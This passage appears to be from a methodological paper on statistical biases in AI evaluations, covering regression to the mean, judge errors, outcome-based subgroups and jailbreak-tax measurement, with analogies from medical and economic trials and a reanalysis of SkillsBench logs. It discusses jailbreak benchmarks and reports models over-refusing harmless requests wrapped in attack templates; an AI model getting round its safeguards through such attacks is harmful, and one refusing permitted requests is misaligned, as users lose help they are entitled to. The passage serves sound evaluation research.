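An evaluator who selects the items that failed their baseline trial has set b to 0. The other three rates will average 25%, the expected true rate of those items, so

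I = 25 − 25 − 25 + 0 = −25 points.

The two interventions appear to interfere with each other. If the evaluator instead selects the items on which A alone failed, p(A) is 0 and the other three rates average 25%:

I = 25 − 0 − 25 + 25 = +25 points.

Now they appear to reinforce each other.

| Condition whose trial defines the groups | I where that trial failed | I where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
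| Neither intervention | −25 points | +25 points |
| A alone | +25 points | −25 points |
| B alone | +25 points | −25 points |
| A and B together | −25 points | +25 points |

Selecting failures makes one rate 25 points too low. This makes I 25 points too low if the formula adds that rate, and 25 points too high if the formula subtracts it. The conditions used for the split can therefore determine whether a paper reports synergy or interference. With single trials and interventions that have no effect, "Does B help where A fails?" and "Do A and B work together on requests that the model refuses?" get opposite answers, even though the questions sound similar.

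Running three trials per condition reduces the error to 12.5 points but does not change its sign. Across all items, *I* averages 0 because the errors in the two groups cancel.

### Items that really change

More trials remove the noise in a measurement, but not the regression that comes from real changes in the items. Suppose a new model version leaves 80% of the items in the Beta(1/2, 1/2) benchmark unchanged and gives the other 20%, chosen at random, new success rates drawn from the same distribution. The average stays at 50%. The success rates of items that failed every baseline trial will appear to rise as follows.

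| Baseline trials per item | Nothing changes | A fifth of items get new rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 30 points |
| 3 | 12.5 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 13.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 10 points |

The last 10 points are real and would appear again in fresh trials. An item that never succeeded has a 20% chance of getting a new rate, and new rates average 50%. But every item had the same chance of a new rate, so the update didn't favour low-baseline items. They rose because their rates had no room to fall.

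Statisticians disagree about whether to count this as regression to the mean. Chiolero and colleagues note that some regard differences in individual response as one of its causes. In Fontanari and Santos's model, random differences in response don't affect the expected slope. Scores in that model have no limits, so random changes are as likely to be up as down at every baseline, and they only spread the scores out. On a scale from 0 to 1, an item at 0 can only stay there or rise. Fontanari and Santos would describe the imaginary update as showing a real dependence of change on baseline, with a slope of −0.2. That description is correct, but it isn't evidence that the update repaired the AI model's weakest areas.

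*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows something similar in real models. Cacioli put 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of two small open-weight models, ten times each. Of the 454 analysed questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved in Llama 3.1 by more than measurement error would readily explain, and none deteriorated. Of the 187 that Llama 3 answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Sampling noise can't account for most of this. With reliabilities above 0.96, it should have raised the score on a question that Llama 3 always got wrong by only about one percentage point on average, but the median shift among the questions Cacioli classed as reliably changed was 50 points.

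The proportions are less trustworthy than the direction. Cacioli excluded the 1,048 questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. A question that Llama 3 had always failed therefore stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once, which inflates the share of low-baseline questions that improved. Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, whereas the new Qwen model did the reverse. Regression to the mean would not by itself produce differences between subjects, so some of the change must have had other causes, which a split by baseline alone would have missed.

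### Errors by the judge

The judge that scores responses in a jailbreak benchmark is a measuring instrument, and it can also add noise. *A New View of Statistics*, an online guide for sports scientists, lists the measuring instrument as one of two sources of the noise behind regression to the mean.

If the judge mislabels 10% of responses at random, in both directions, then items in the Beta(1/2, 1/2) benchmark that are scored as failures on a single baseline trial will appear to rise by 34 points under a useless intervention, compared with 25 without judge error. For items scored as failures on all three of three baseline trials, the rise is about 22 points instead of 12.5. Even if the model were perfectly consistent, with half the items always succeeding and half always failing, this judge would produce an apparent rise of 18 points after a single baseline trial, as long as it made its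 errors independently on each trial. Larsen's judge did make errors of this kind, sometimes giving different labels to identical responses.

Errors at the ends of a scale can go in only one direction. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) compares automatic scores with experts' scores for physics answers marked from 0 to 2. One scorer matched the experts on 71.6% of answers, scored 15.5% too high and 12.9% too low. Any error on an answer that deserved 0 had to be too high, and any error on one that deserved 2 had to be too low. A yes-or-no judgement has only two values, both at the ends of the scale, so every error either counts a refusal as a successful jailbreak or counts a harmful answer as a failed one.

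That study also found that scorers tended to mark down answers written in weaker language, an error that doesn't average out. A jailbreak judge might likewise score any response that opens with a long disclaimer as a refusal. Rerunning the item would produce the same disclaimer and the same error, so its baseline would stay at 0, with no regression to the mean. If an intervention then shortened the disclaimer, the judge would start to detect the harmful content, and the score could jump from 0 to 1 even though the model was giving the same help as before. More trials would only make that jump look more certain. To find the error, someone would have to compare the judge's labels with the responses in both conditions.

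## Selecting items by what happened under the intervention

A baseline split sorts items by results obtained without the intervention, so chance can put an item in the wrong group but the intervention cannot. Some analyses instead select items by their results under the intervention, which means the intervention affects which items are compared. For example, an evaluator might study only the prompts on which an attack worked, score only the responses that were not refusals, or count only the items whose result changed.

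Medical statisticians call such a selection an improper subgroup, because membership depends on something that happened after treatment began and that the treatment may have influenced. Members of a proper subgroup share a characteristic that existed before treatment, such as sex. Yusuf and colleagues warned against improper subgroups in 1991, but Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, complained that medical journals were still full of them. Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014), in *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, give the example of analysing only patients who kept to their assigned treatment. If a new drug is harmful, patients whose test results worsen may stop taking it and drop out of the analysis, which makes the drug look safer than it is.

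Randomisation makes the two arms of a trial alike on average when patients enrol, but the patients who remain at the end may differ. Hirji and Fagerland re-examine a trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, in 95 people with suspected heart attacks. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients remaining on the drug had severe arrhythmia, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and the investigators concluded that the drug worked. But nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo. The drug's advantage disappeared when Hirji and Fagerland counted dead and missing patients as having the worst outcome. Of the 48 people assigned to the drug, 22 were known to be alive and free of severe arrhythmia, as were 21 of the 47 assigned to placebo.

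They also describe a hypothetical trial in which the drug's only effect is to kill every patient who began with severe arrhythmia. Half of those patients would have survived on placebo. Among survivors, the rate of severe arrhythmia is 20% on the drug and 47% on placebo, so the drug appears to prevent severe arrhythmia when it has only killed the patients who started with it.

### Sixty answers instead of ten

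Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 requests, and a judge gives those answers a mean quality of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an intervention, the model answers the same 10 equally well and also answers 50 more, with a mean quality of 0.4. Mean quality among answered requests falls from 0.80 to

(10 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.4) / 60 = 0.47,

although no answer got worse. An evaluator who read the fall as an effect would report that the intervention had cost the model about two-fifths of its ability.

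Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two causes, and selecting on it can make the causes appear related even when they are not. Here the collider is whether the model answers, which depends on both the intervention and the request. Suppose the first 10 requests are simple and the other 90 are complicated. Simple requests make up 10% of the benchmark in both conditions, but 100% of answered requests without the intervention and only 17% with it, so the comparison is between simple requests and mostly complicated ones. The bias can also make an intervention look better than it is. A defence that made the model refuse the 50 complicated requests again would raise mean quality from 0.47 to 0.80 without improving any answer.

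Regression to the mean adds to the problem when evaluators keep only the items on which an attack worked. In the Beta(1/2, 1/2) benchmark with one trial per item, even an attack with no effect appears to add 25 points on those items.

Keeping only the items that changed can exaggerate an effect even more. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compares pairs of prompts with different parts translated. In one Spanish comparison, eight of 130 pairs gave differing results, seven in one direction and one in the other. The net difference is 6 out of 130, or 4.6 percentage points, but among the eight pairs alone it would be 75 points. A significance test on those eight alone is valid, because changes should be equally likely in both directions if there is no effect, but an estimate of the effect's size needs all 130. Cacioli made a milder selection of this kind by excluding questions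 whose scores did not change. Selection by outcome also inflated a timeout ratio in SkillsBench, a benchmark for AI agents.

### Whether jailbreaks make models less capable

Jailbreak researchers face the answered-requests problem when they ask whether an attack damages the quality of a model's answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that many jailbreaks produced responses that were not refusals but were too vague or incoherent to help anyone. Their benchmark scores each response as

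(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 and stays in the average, so every jailbreak has the same denominator. However, a low average could mean many refusals or many poor answers.

Souly and colleagues tried to remove refusals from the experiment to isolate the quality of answers. They tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests with Dolphin, a model trained to undo its safety training, and on 171 harmless exam questions with GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce lower scores. If a model answers everything, each average covers the same items, so a lower score means worse answers.

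The test on harmless questions assumes that a jailbreak never causes a model to refuse a harmless question. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that it can, at least in small models. When they put unaltered harmless requests inside an attack's template, refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10% to 83%, while refusals by Qwen2.5 7B barely changed. If GPT-4o refused any of the exam questions, its score would have fallen without any loss of ability. The Dolphin test is more convincing because that model had little tendency to refuse.

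Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, applied jailbreaks, and compared the answers with the original model's. They define the jailbreak tax as

(baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / baseline accuracy.

Baseline accuracy covers all questions, not just those answered under the attack, so the two accuracies can describe different sets of questions. Nikolić and colleagues chose this measure to separate the quality of answers from an attack's success in getting them. But the original Llama 3.1 70B got 20.8% of the biology questions wrong, and one attack obtained answers to fewer than 20% of them. The original model might have got anywhere from none to all of those answered questions right, so the attack could have caused a real loss of accuracy despite its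 small measured tax.

Selection is a much less plausible explanation for the largest losses. One attack cut accuracy on school maths by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. The original model got only 6.1% of the questions wrong, so selection alone could produce that fall only if the model answered fewer than about 7% of them under the attack. In a separate test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered over 99% of questions under some attacks, so selection could have had almost no effect in those cases. Accuracy in that test fell by up to 26%.

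More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on harmless biology questions. They kept every question in the denominator and counted refusals as wrong answers. The average loss, as a share of baseline accuracy, was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues report the best of ten prompting strategies, so the figures describe a persistent attacker. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Jailbreaks can cause a real loss of capability, but its size depends heavily on the attack and the model.

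### Understood prompts and missing controls

Evaluators sometimes count only the prompts that the model understood, since a failure to help with an unreadable request reveals little about safety. But translating or encoding a prompt affects whether the model understands it, so this restriction also creates an improper subgroup. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the unrestricted difference was 5.3 points for both Spanish and Chinese. Among understood prompts, it was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. In a pilot, the same restriction reduced another effect from 7.2 to 3.8 points. The study uses the restricted figures only as a sensitivity check.

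The test of understanding may be faulty. Zhang and colleagues asked models to restate encoded requests, and their original scoring rule rejected restatements with even one wrong word. Correcting the rule reclassified 328 results as understood. They list the original rule among the errors that make models look safer, because it removes readable prompts from the denominator.

The results also depended on how Zhang and colleagues treated responses that merely repeated the encoded text. For one model and encoding, the refusal rate was 46 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The gap became 69 points when they dropped these responses, 17 when they counted them as refusals, and 24 when they counted them as non-refusals. Dropping them left only 33 of the 100 harmful requests and 26 of the 100 harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that results this sensitive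 should not be reported as findings.

A benchmark with no harmless requests can mislead even if it keeps every harmful one. Under another encoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful requests, but also 99% of harmless ones. In plain text, its rates were 92% and 10%. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of encoded harmful requests and 30% of encoded harmless ones. Llama would look slightly safer on the harmful requests alone, although only Qwen's refusals still depended on whether the request was harmful.

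*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that if evaluators discard refusals before scoring a test of social bias, they cannot see whether the model refuses prompts about some nationalities more often than others.

### What evaluators can estimate

In the answered-requests example, three reasonable measures give three different results.

| Measure | Without the intervention | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
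| Mean quality of answered requests | 0.80 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Mean score of all 100 requests, with refusals scored 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | +0.20 |
| Mean quality of the 10 requests answered in both conditions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Scoring all 100 requests measures a real effect of the intervention. Hirji and Fagerland likewise recommend scoring everyone who was randomised in a trial. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) cautions that such a score mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. Here the score mixes willingness to answer with answer quality, and the whole gain comes from new answers. The score for a refusal is also a value judgement. Zero makes sense for a harmful request, because a refusal gives an attacker nothing, but refusing a harmless medical question may be better than answering it wrongly.

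To find out whether the answers themselves got worse, evaluators need the requests that the model would answer in both conditions. Statisticians call groups defined by what would happen in each condition principal strata. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) describes four such groups of patients: those who would survive with or without treatment, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. If "survive" is replaced with "be answered", the example has 10, 50, 0 and 40 requests in these groups, in that order. Only requests in the first group have answers in both conditions to compare.

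Doctors can't usually identify the patients who would survive under either treatment, because each patient receives only one. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, a randomised trial can show how many patients survive under each treatment but not how many would survive under both. People evaluating an AI model can run every request in both conditions and compare quality on the requests answered both times. Each request then carries the same weight in both averages. If a model answers a request only occasionally, it may do so mainly when its answer is mild, so some selection can remain within that request.

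If evaluators used different requests in each condition, or kept only the overall scores, they may still be able to bound the effect. Suppose they know that the 60 scores with the intervention consist of ten at 0.8 and fifty at 0.4, but not which request received which score. If the intervention never turns an answer into a refusal, ten of those scores belong to the requests that the model already answered. Those ten scores could average anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The same requests averaged 0.8 without the intervention, so the effect on them lies between −0.4 and 0. If the evaluators know only the mean of 0.47, the range is −0.8 to +0.2.

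*A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (2024) discusses this assumption, called monotonicity, and cites Lee (2009), who used it to bound the effect of Job Corps, a US training programme, on wages. Another common assumption is that the group present in both conditions does at least as well as the others. In the example, this would narrow the first range to between −0.33 and 0.

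Assuming monotonicity is risky for jailbreaks, because an attack can make a model refuse more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, encoding harmful requests raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate from 38% to 91%. Without monotonicity, the 10 requests answered in one condition and the 60 answered in the other might not overlap, and we could learn nothing from the overall scores about the effect on requests answered in both.

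Yang and Ding (2018), in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, acknowledge that many such bounds are too wide to be useful. Even a small share of missing responses can matter. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgements, excluded 7.09% of responses because software could not interpret them. Its bounds on the standardised effect run from −0.32, a modest effect, to −0.03, almost none.

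### When a conditional rate is useful

The mean of 0.47 still correctly describes the answered requests. It is the figure to use, rather than the average of 0.28 over all requests, when someone has an answer from the model and wants to know how good it is likely to be. Similarly, Nikolić and colleagues can report how often jailbroken answers are correct without claiming anything about which questions the model would otherwise have answered.

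It is a mistake to treat a difference between two such figures as the intervention's effect on quality. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) makes this distinction for its own results and adds that careful reporting cannot turn the difference into an effect. Reporting the answer rate still lets readers see when the two sets differ. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified every response before scoring any of them. Models gave valid answers 71.9% of the time when asked to put an exchange rate on two outcomes, and 92.3% in a qualitative format. An average over valid answers alone would leave out more than a quarter of the exchange-rate responses and fewer than a tenth of the qualitative ones.

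## Evidence from randomised trials outside AI

Economists and medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a treatment works best for the people who would do worst without it. Nobody can observe how a treated person would have fared untreated, so researchers often predict it. They fit a regression to the control group that predicts outcomes from characteristics recorded before the trial, such as age and previous earnings. They then use it to predict an untreated outcome for everyone in the trial, sort participants into low, middle and high groups by that prediction, and estimate the treatment's effect in each group.

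Abadie, Chingos and West (2013), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, call this practice endogenous stratification because the trial's own outcomes help define the groups. The error comes from overfitting, as the regression partly fits the good and bad luck of the particular people in the control group. The groups are not improper subgroups, since treatment can't change anyone's age or past earnings.

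### How luck moves controls between groups

For anyone in the control group,

predicted outcome = (1 − h) × prediction from the other controls + h × own outcome.

The weight h, called leverage, lies between 0 and 1. Its average is the number of coefficients in the regression divided by the number of controls. The job-training trial described below had about 21 coefficients and 849 controls, so h averaged about 2.5%. Suppose a regression on the other controls predicts that a man will earn $18,000, but he has bad luck and earns nothing. With h at 2.5%, including him in the regression lowers his own prediction to $17,550, which moves him into the low group if the cutoff is $17,800.

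Good luck pushes controls towards the high group, so unlucky controls are overrepresented in the low group and lucky ones in the high group. Treated men's predictions come from the same regression, but their own earnings weren't used to fit it, so their luck doesn't affect which group they are in. In the low group, treated men with average luck are therefore compared with controls who had bad luck, which makes the treatment look better than it is. In the high group, the controls had good luck, so the treatment looks worse than it is.

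The bias grows with the number of predictors and shrinks as the control group gets larger. Abadie and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, using an outcome with a standard deviation of 10. With 200 participants and 10 predictors, the low group appeared to gain 2.2 and the high group to lose 2.3. With 40 predictors, both errors were about 4.1. Increasing the sample to 5,000 reduced them to 0.16. In a World Bank blog post, *Endogenous stratification*, the economist David McKenzie warns that the bias can still be substantial with around 1,000 participants.

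Leverage, h, reaches its maximum of 1 in a baseline split with one trial per item, because each item's prediction is just its own result. Enlarging the benchmark doesn't lower h, because each new item adds another unknown baseline. In a job-training trial, by contrast, adding controls lowers each person's leverage, since the same 21 coefficients are estimated from more people.

### Two ways to keep an outcome out of its own prediction

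The leave-one-out estimator predicts each control's outcome from a regression that omits that person. Predictions for treated participants still come from the full control group. Chance variation in a person's outcome therefore can't affect the prediction for that person.

In the repeated split-sample estimator, researchers randomly divide the controls into two halves. They fit the regression to one half and use it to sort the other half and all the treated participants into subgroups, then compare treated and control outcomes within each subgroup to estimate the effects. They repeat this with many random divisions and average the results.

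### Job training

The US Department of Labor commissioned the National JTPA Study in the late 1980s to test a job-training programme. The study randomly assigned eligible applicants either to an offer of training or to a control group barred from the programme for 18 months. Abadie and colleagues analysed 1,681 men who received the offer and 849 who did not. Those offered training earned $1,516 more on average over the next 30 months, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The next table gives the estimated gain in each group, with asterisks marking significance at the 5% level.

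| How the men were grouped | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all controls | $2,380* | −$719 | $2,397 |
| Leave-one-out | $574 | $35 | $3,647* |
| Repeated split-sample (100 splits) | $789 | $254 | $3,569* |
| Earnings in the year before the trial | $1,279 | −$68 | $3,972* |

Someone using the first method would probably report that training helped the men with the poorest prospects, since only their estimated gain was significant. The high group's estimated gain was $18 larger and missed significance only because it was noisier, so this conclusion would have been weak even without overfitting. Both corrected methods lower the low group's estimated gain to under $800 and put the high group's at about $3,600. Grouping the men by their earnings before the trial gives much the same pattern, and it can't overfit because it involves no regression.

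The corrected figures suggest that a programme manager who relied on the first row would have directed training towards the wrong men. They don't firmly establish that training worked better for men with good prospects, because the gap between the low and high groups is only about one and a half times its standard error.

A simulation gives better evidence of the bias because the true effect is known. Abadie and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets with the same numbers of treated men and controls and realistic earnings, in which training had no effect. Using all the controls produced an average estimated gain of $1,018 in the low group and an average estimated loss of $1,082 in the high group. The false positive rate in the low group was 15% instead of the intended 5%. The average error was under $100 with leave-one-out and about $20 or less with repeated splits.

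A single split also removed the bias, but it was no more accurate than the biased method. It uses half the controls to fit the regression and the other half to measure the effect, so the estimate depends heavily on which half each person lands in. Its typical error in the low group, counting both bias and chance, was $1,501, compared with $1,492 for the biased method and $1,032 when averaging over 100 splits. *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) shows the same instability in a related method. When one simulated dataset was split 50 different ways, some splits gave the wrong sign for an individual's estimated effect.

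Averaging over repeated splits reduces the variation that comes from how the data were split, but not the variation that comes from who was sampled. A hundred splits of 849 controls, for example, still contain only 849 people. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends presenting repeated estimates as a distribution of dependent results.

### Class sizes and college grants

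Project STAR randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to small or regular classes. Abadie and colleagues used data on 3,764 pupils who joined in kindergarten. Small classes raised end-of-year maths scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. This estimate adjusts for school and pupil characteristics because the chance of being assigned to a small class varied between schools.

With a regression on all controls, the low group gained 0.39 and the middle group 0.30, but the high group had a significant loss of 0.12, which would mean that smaller classes harmed a third of pupils. The loss shrank to 0.04 with repeated splits and 0.07 with leave-one-out, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The gap between the low and high groups fell from 0.52 to 0.35 with repeated splits, but was still nearly five times its standard error. Overfitting had created the apparent harm and exaggerated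 a difference between the groups that was probably real.

Leave-one-out can fail on the same data. If the regression omits the school and uses only race, sex and eligibility for free lunches, it has only eight possible predictions, and hundreds of pupils can share one that falls exactly on a group boundary. Leaving out a low-scoring pupil raises that pupil's prediction and moves them out of the low group, while leaving out a high-scoring pupil lowers the prediction and keeps them in it. The low group then has too few low-scoring controls, so the treatment looks worse there than it is. Overfitting is negligible in this case, and the uncorrected method is less biased than leave-one-out.

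*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes a related fault in tests of prediction models. Removing a positive case slightly raises the share of negatives in the remaining data, and vice versa, so predictions shift away from the true label of the case left out. When several cases were left out at a time, keeping the same balance of positives and negatives each time removed the problem.

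A study of a need-based college grant in Wisconsin attracted more public attention. Sara Goldrick-Rab and colleagues reported in 2011 that the grant had no overall effect on whether students stayed in college. When they grouped students by their predicted likelihood of staying, they found that the grant raised enrolment three years later by 17 percentage points in the bottom third and lowered it by 15 points in the top third. They called the findings exploratory, but the education press covered them widely. Abadie and colleagues didn't reanalyse these data, so the size of the bias is unknown, but it would be expected to push both estimates in the direction reported. The same researchers who studied the grant left these estimates out of a later working paper on it.

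### Risk and benefit in medicine

In the 1990s, medical researchers had a version of this argument about whole trials instead of individual patients. When they combined the results of several trials in a meta-analysis, they often asked whether the treatment helped more in trials whose patients were at higher risk. They measured risk by the share of control patients who died or had another bad outcome, and plotted each trial's benefit against it.

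In 1996, Sharp, Thompson and Altman called this analysis flawed and seriously misleading because of regression to the mean. A trial's benefit is calculated from its control group's rate, just as an item's change is calculated from its baseline. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the true death rate is 20% in every trial. A trial in which 28% of controls happen to die will look high-risk and show, on average, a benefit of 8 points. A trial in which 12% of controls die will look low-risk and show, on average, a harm of 8 points. The error is worst when trials are small or their true risks differ little.

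Sharp and colleagues found that plotting the treated group's rate against the control group's was usually biased too. They preferred to relate the effect to characteristics measured in patients before treatment. Part of the dispute was about what should replace the faulty plot. The statistician Stephen Senn replied with a letter, *Relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis* (1996), and defended "label invariance" in its subtitle. This standard requires, roughly, that conclusions not depend on which arm is called the control. Oldham's plot of change against the average of two measurements meets it, but a plot against the control group's rate doesn't.

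### Risk scores from other patients

Doctors now have a better way to find out whether high-risk patients benefit more from a treatment. They take a risk model already developed and validated on other patients, score each participant using characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, group participants by score, and compare the two arms within each group. A participant's outcome can't affect which group they are in, and the same rule sorts both arms.

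The strongest case for grouping patients by baseline risk is that it can change treatment decisions. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in cancer patients. The drug roughly halved the rate of clots overall. But the 67% of patients whose predicted risk was below 8% on an external score got no benefit and had more bleeding.

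Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that used prediction models to look for differences in treatment effects. Thirty-one analyses grouped patients by risk, 14 of them using an external model. Of the 23 risk analyses that claimed a difference, the reviewers judged 20 (87%) credible. Among analyses that tried to predict each patient's treatment effect directly, they judged only 32% credible. These percentages measure how many analyses met the reviewers' credibility criteria, not how many findings were correct. The criteria favour analyses that test one factor with strong prior support, which gives risk models an advantage, as Selby and colleagues acknowledge.

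In 13 of those 23 analyses, the benefit in percentage points differed between groups but the relative effect did not, a pattern Selby and colleagues call risk magnification. In one analysis of prostate cancer, surgery had the same relative effect at every level of risk, but it would lower 15-year mortality by only about 0.2 percentage points among the lowest-risk quarter of current patients.

The pattern can also be reversed, with lower-risk patients benefiting more. Among very premature babies, vitamin A injections helped protect the half at lower predicted risk from lung disease, but there was no sign of benefit in the highest-risk quarter.

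### When the risk model comes from the same trial

When no external model exists, researchers can build one from the trial itself. The usual advice is to fit it to both arms together, without including who received the treatment. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* explains that otherwise the model may fit one arm better than the other, which can create false differences in the treatment's effect. With a model fitted to both arms, if the treatment has no effect, chance affects the sorting of treated patients and controls into risk groups equally, so the errors cancel.

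In *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 3,010 stroke patients who had received either alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, or a placebo. The drug made no clear difference overall to the share who were alive and independent six months later, but its effect varied strongly with the predicted chance of recovery (p = 0.0003). It possibly helped the half of patients with the poorest chances and possibly harmed the quarter with the best. Overfitting to the controls, which would produce the same pattern, is unlikely here because the model used both arms and had about 3,000 patients for some twenty predictors. The finding still needs testing in other patients.

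The choice of model can also matter. Xu, Vanghelof and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome risk model development for heterogeneity of treatment effect analyses*, used three risk models to group American participants in a trial of daily aspirin for older people. The trial had found no overall effect on death, dementia or disability. In each model's highest-risk group, aspirin appeared to reduce these outcomes, by 15.1, 13.7 and 17.0 percentage points respectively. Only the first model's groups differed significantly from one another, although the three estimates were similar, and the third model's highest-risk group contained only 41 people.

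Selby and colleagues classify the first of these models as external, but according to Xu and colleagues, its developers built it with data from all 19,114 trial participants, including the Americans. Overfitting should be slight with so many people, but the model was still applied to patients whose data had helped build it.

Even a perfect risk score can miss differences in treatment effect. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* points out that grouping patients by risk lets the estimated effect vary only with the score. Selby and colleagues report that in trials of steroids for pneumonia, the benefit depended mainly on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that the risk model did not include.

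### From patients to prompts

The principle behind all these repairs also applies to benchmarks. A result used in assigning an item to a group shouldn't also serve as that item's baseline when evaluators calculate the effect. The nearest equivalent of an external risk score would be a rating of each request, fixed before the study and based on other evidence, such as the request's subject or how earlier models responded to it. Such a rating could still predict a new model's responses poorly.

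Fitting a risk model to both arms of a trial together transfers less well to AI evaluations. Each patient's outcome contributes only a little to the risk model, but an evaluator who groups items by their pooled results places each item entirely by its own outcomes. If each item is run once per condition, items that failed twice or succeeded twice show no change by definition, so any effect appears only among items with one success and one failure.

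The main difference is that evaluators can run the same item repeatedly in both conditions, which doctors usually can't do with a patient. Evaluators can therefore use some of the baseline runs to form the groups and others to measure the effect, instead of using a regression to predict each item's baseline.

Two baseline trials per item are enough to compare the methods. On the benchmark whose true success rates follow a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, items that fail both baseline trials will succeed 16.7% of the time with an intervention that does nothing. Using both trials to group the items and to measure their baseline success rate therefore gives a false gain of 16.7 points.

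Leave-one-out would group each baseline trial by the result of the other. When the other trial failed, the baseline trial succeeds 25% of the time. The intervention trials, which are grouped by both baseline results, succeed 16.7% of the time in the low group, so the intervention appears to lower the success rate by 8.3 percentage points. The same boundary problem arose in the class-size data. If evaluators instead use the first baseline trial to group the item in both conditions and the second to measure its baseline, both rates are 25% and the false effect disappears. They can then swap the two trials and average the results to use all the data.

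## A reanalysis of benchmark logs

Splitting and swapping baseline trials requires the result of every trial, which SkillsBench provides in its public logs. SkillsBench tests capability rather than safety, and has coding agents attempt practical computing tasks with and without written instructions. Its logs are useful here because they have the same structure as a jailbreak study with a baseline split, with a few trials per item in each of two conditions and every score between 0 and 1.

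A skill is a folder of guidance, reference material and scripts that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations, each a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, on 87 tasks. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the pass rate fell on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues read transcripts from those tasks and described three ways skills do harm, such as steering the agent towards a needlessly heavy method. The evidence that skills lowered performance on these tasks is weak. Each task had 54 trials per condition, so the largest fall, 7.4 points, is a net difference of four trials, and some of the falls that Li and colleagues explain are a net difference of one trial.

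Other researchers have used such gains and losses to decide which skills an agent should load. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Haozhe Zhang and Zhen Long ask whether the losses are real and whether avoiding them improves results.

### Which cells could fall

Zhang and Long began with 9,420 trial records from two public exports. After removing trials without a valid score, trials with no counterpart in the other condition and a few others, they had 7,554. These form 1,421 cells, where a cell is one task attempted by one configuration in both conditions. No cell has more than three trials per condition, and 219 have only one trial in at least one condition. The exports cover 28 configurations, compared with 18 in the published benchmark results, so the averages differ slightly. Across cells, skills raised the mean score by 18.7 points, from 30.1% to 48.8%.

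| Baseline (score without skills) | Cells | Fell with skills | Unchanged | Rose with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 823 | 0 | 458 | 365 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 339 | 103 | 54 | 182 |
| 1 | 259 | 66 | 193 | 0 |
| All | 1,421 | 169 | 705 | 547 |

The bounds account for both zeros in the table. The 823 cells with a baseline of 0 could not fall, and the 259 with a baseline of 1 could not rise. Only the 598 cells with a baseline above 0 could have a loss, and 28% of them did. The overall loss rate of 11.9% therefore depends heavily on how many cells start at 0.

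The second export, which has stronger models, has a higher average baseline than the first (31.7% against 26.7%), a smaller average gain (17.0 points against 22.0) and a larger share of losing cells (12.8% against 10.0%). A higher baseline gives more cells a chance to fall and leaves less room to rise, so this pattern could appear without any change in how skills work, and it isn't enough to show that skills hinder better models.

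Zhang and Long found a similar problem when they looked for features of skills that might cause harm. Nine tasks had odd skill folders, which contained, for example, leftover placeholder files or a different algorithm from the one in the official solution. Cells from those tasks lost 20.9% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the rest, but their average baseline was also much higher, at 47.5% against 28.2%. Among cells with a baseline above 0, the loss rates were 32.6% and 27.5%, and the interval for the difference runs from −6 to +19 points.

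### Shuffling the labels

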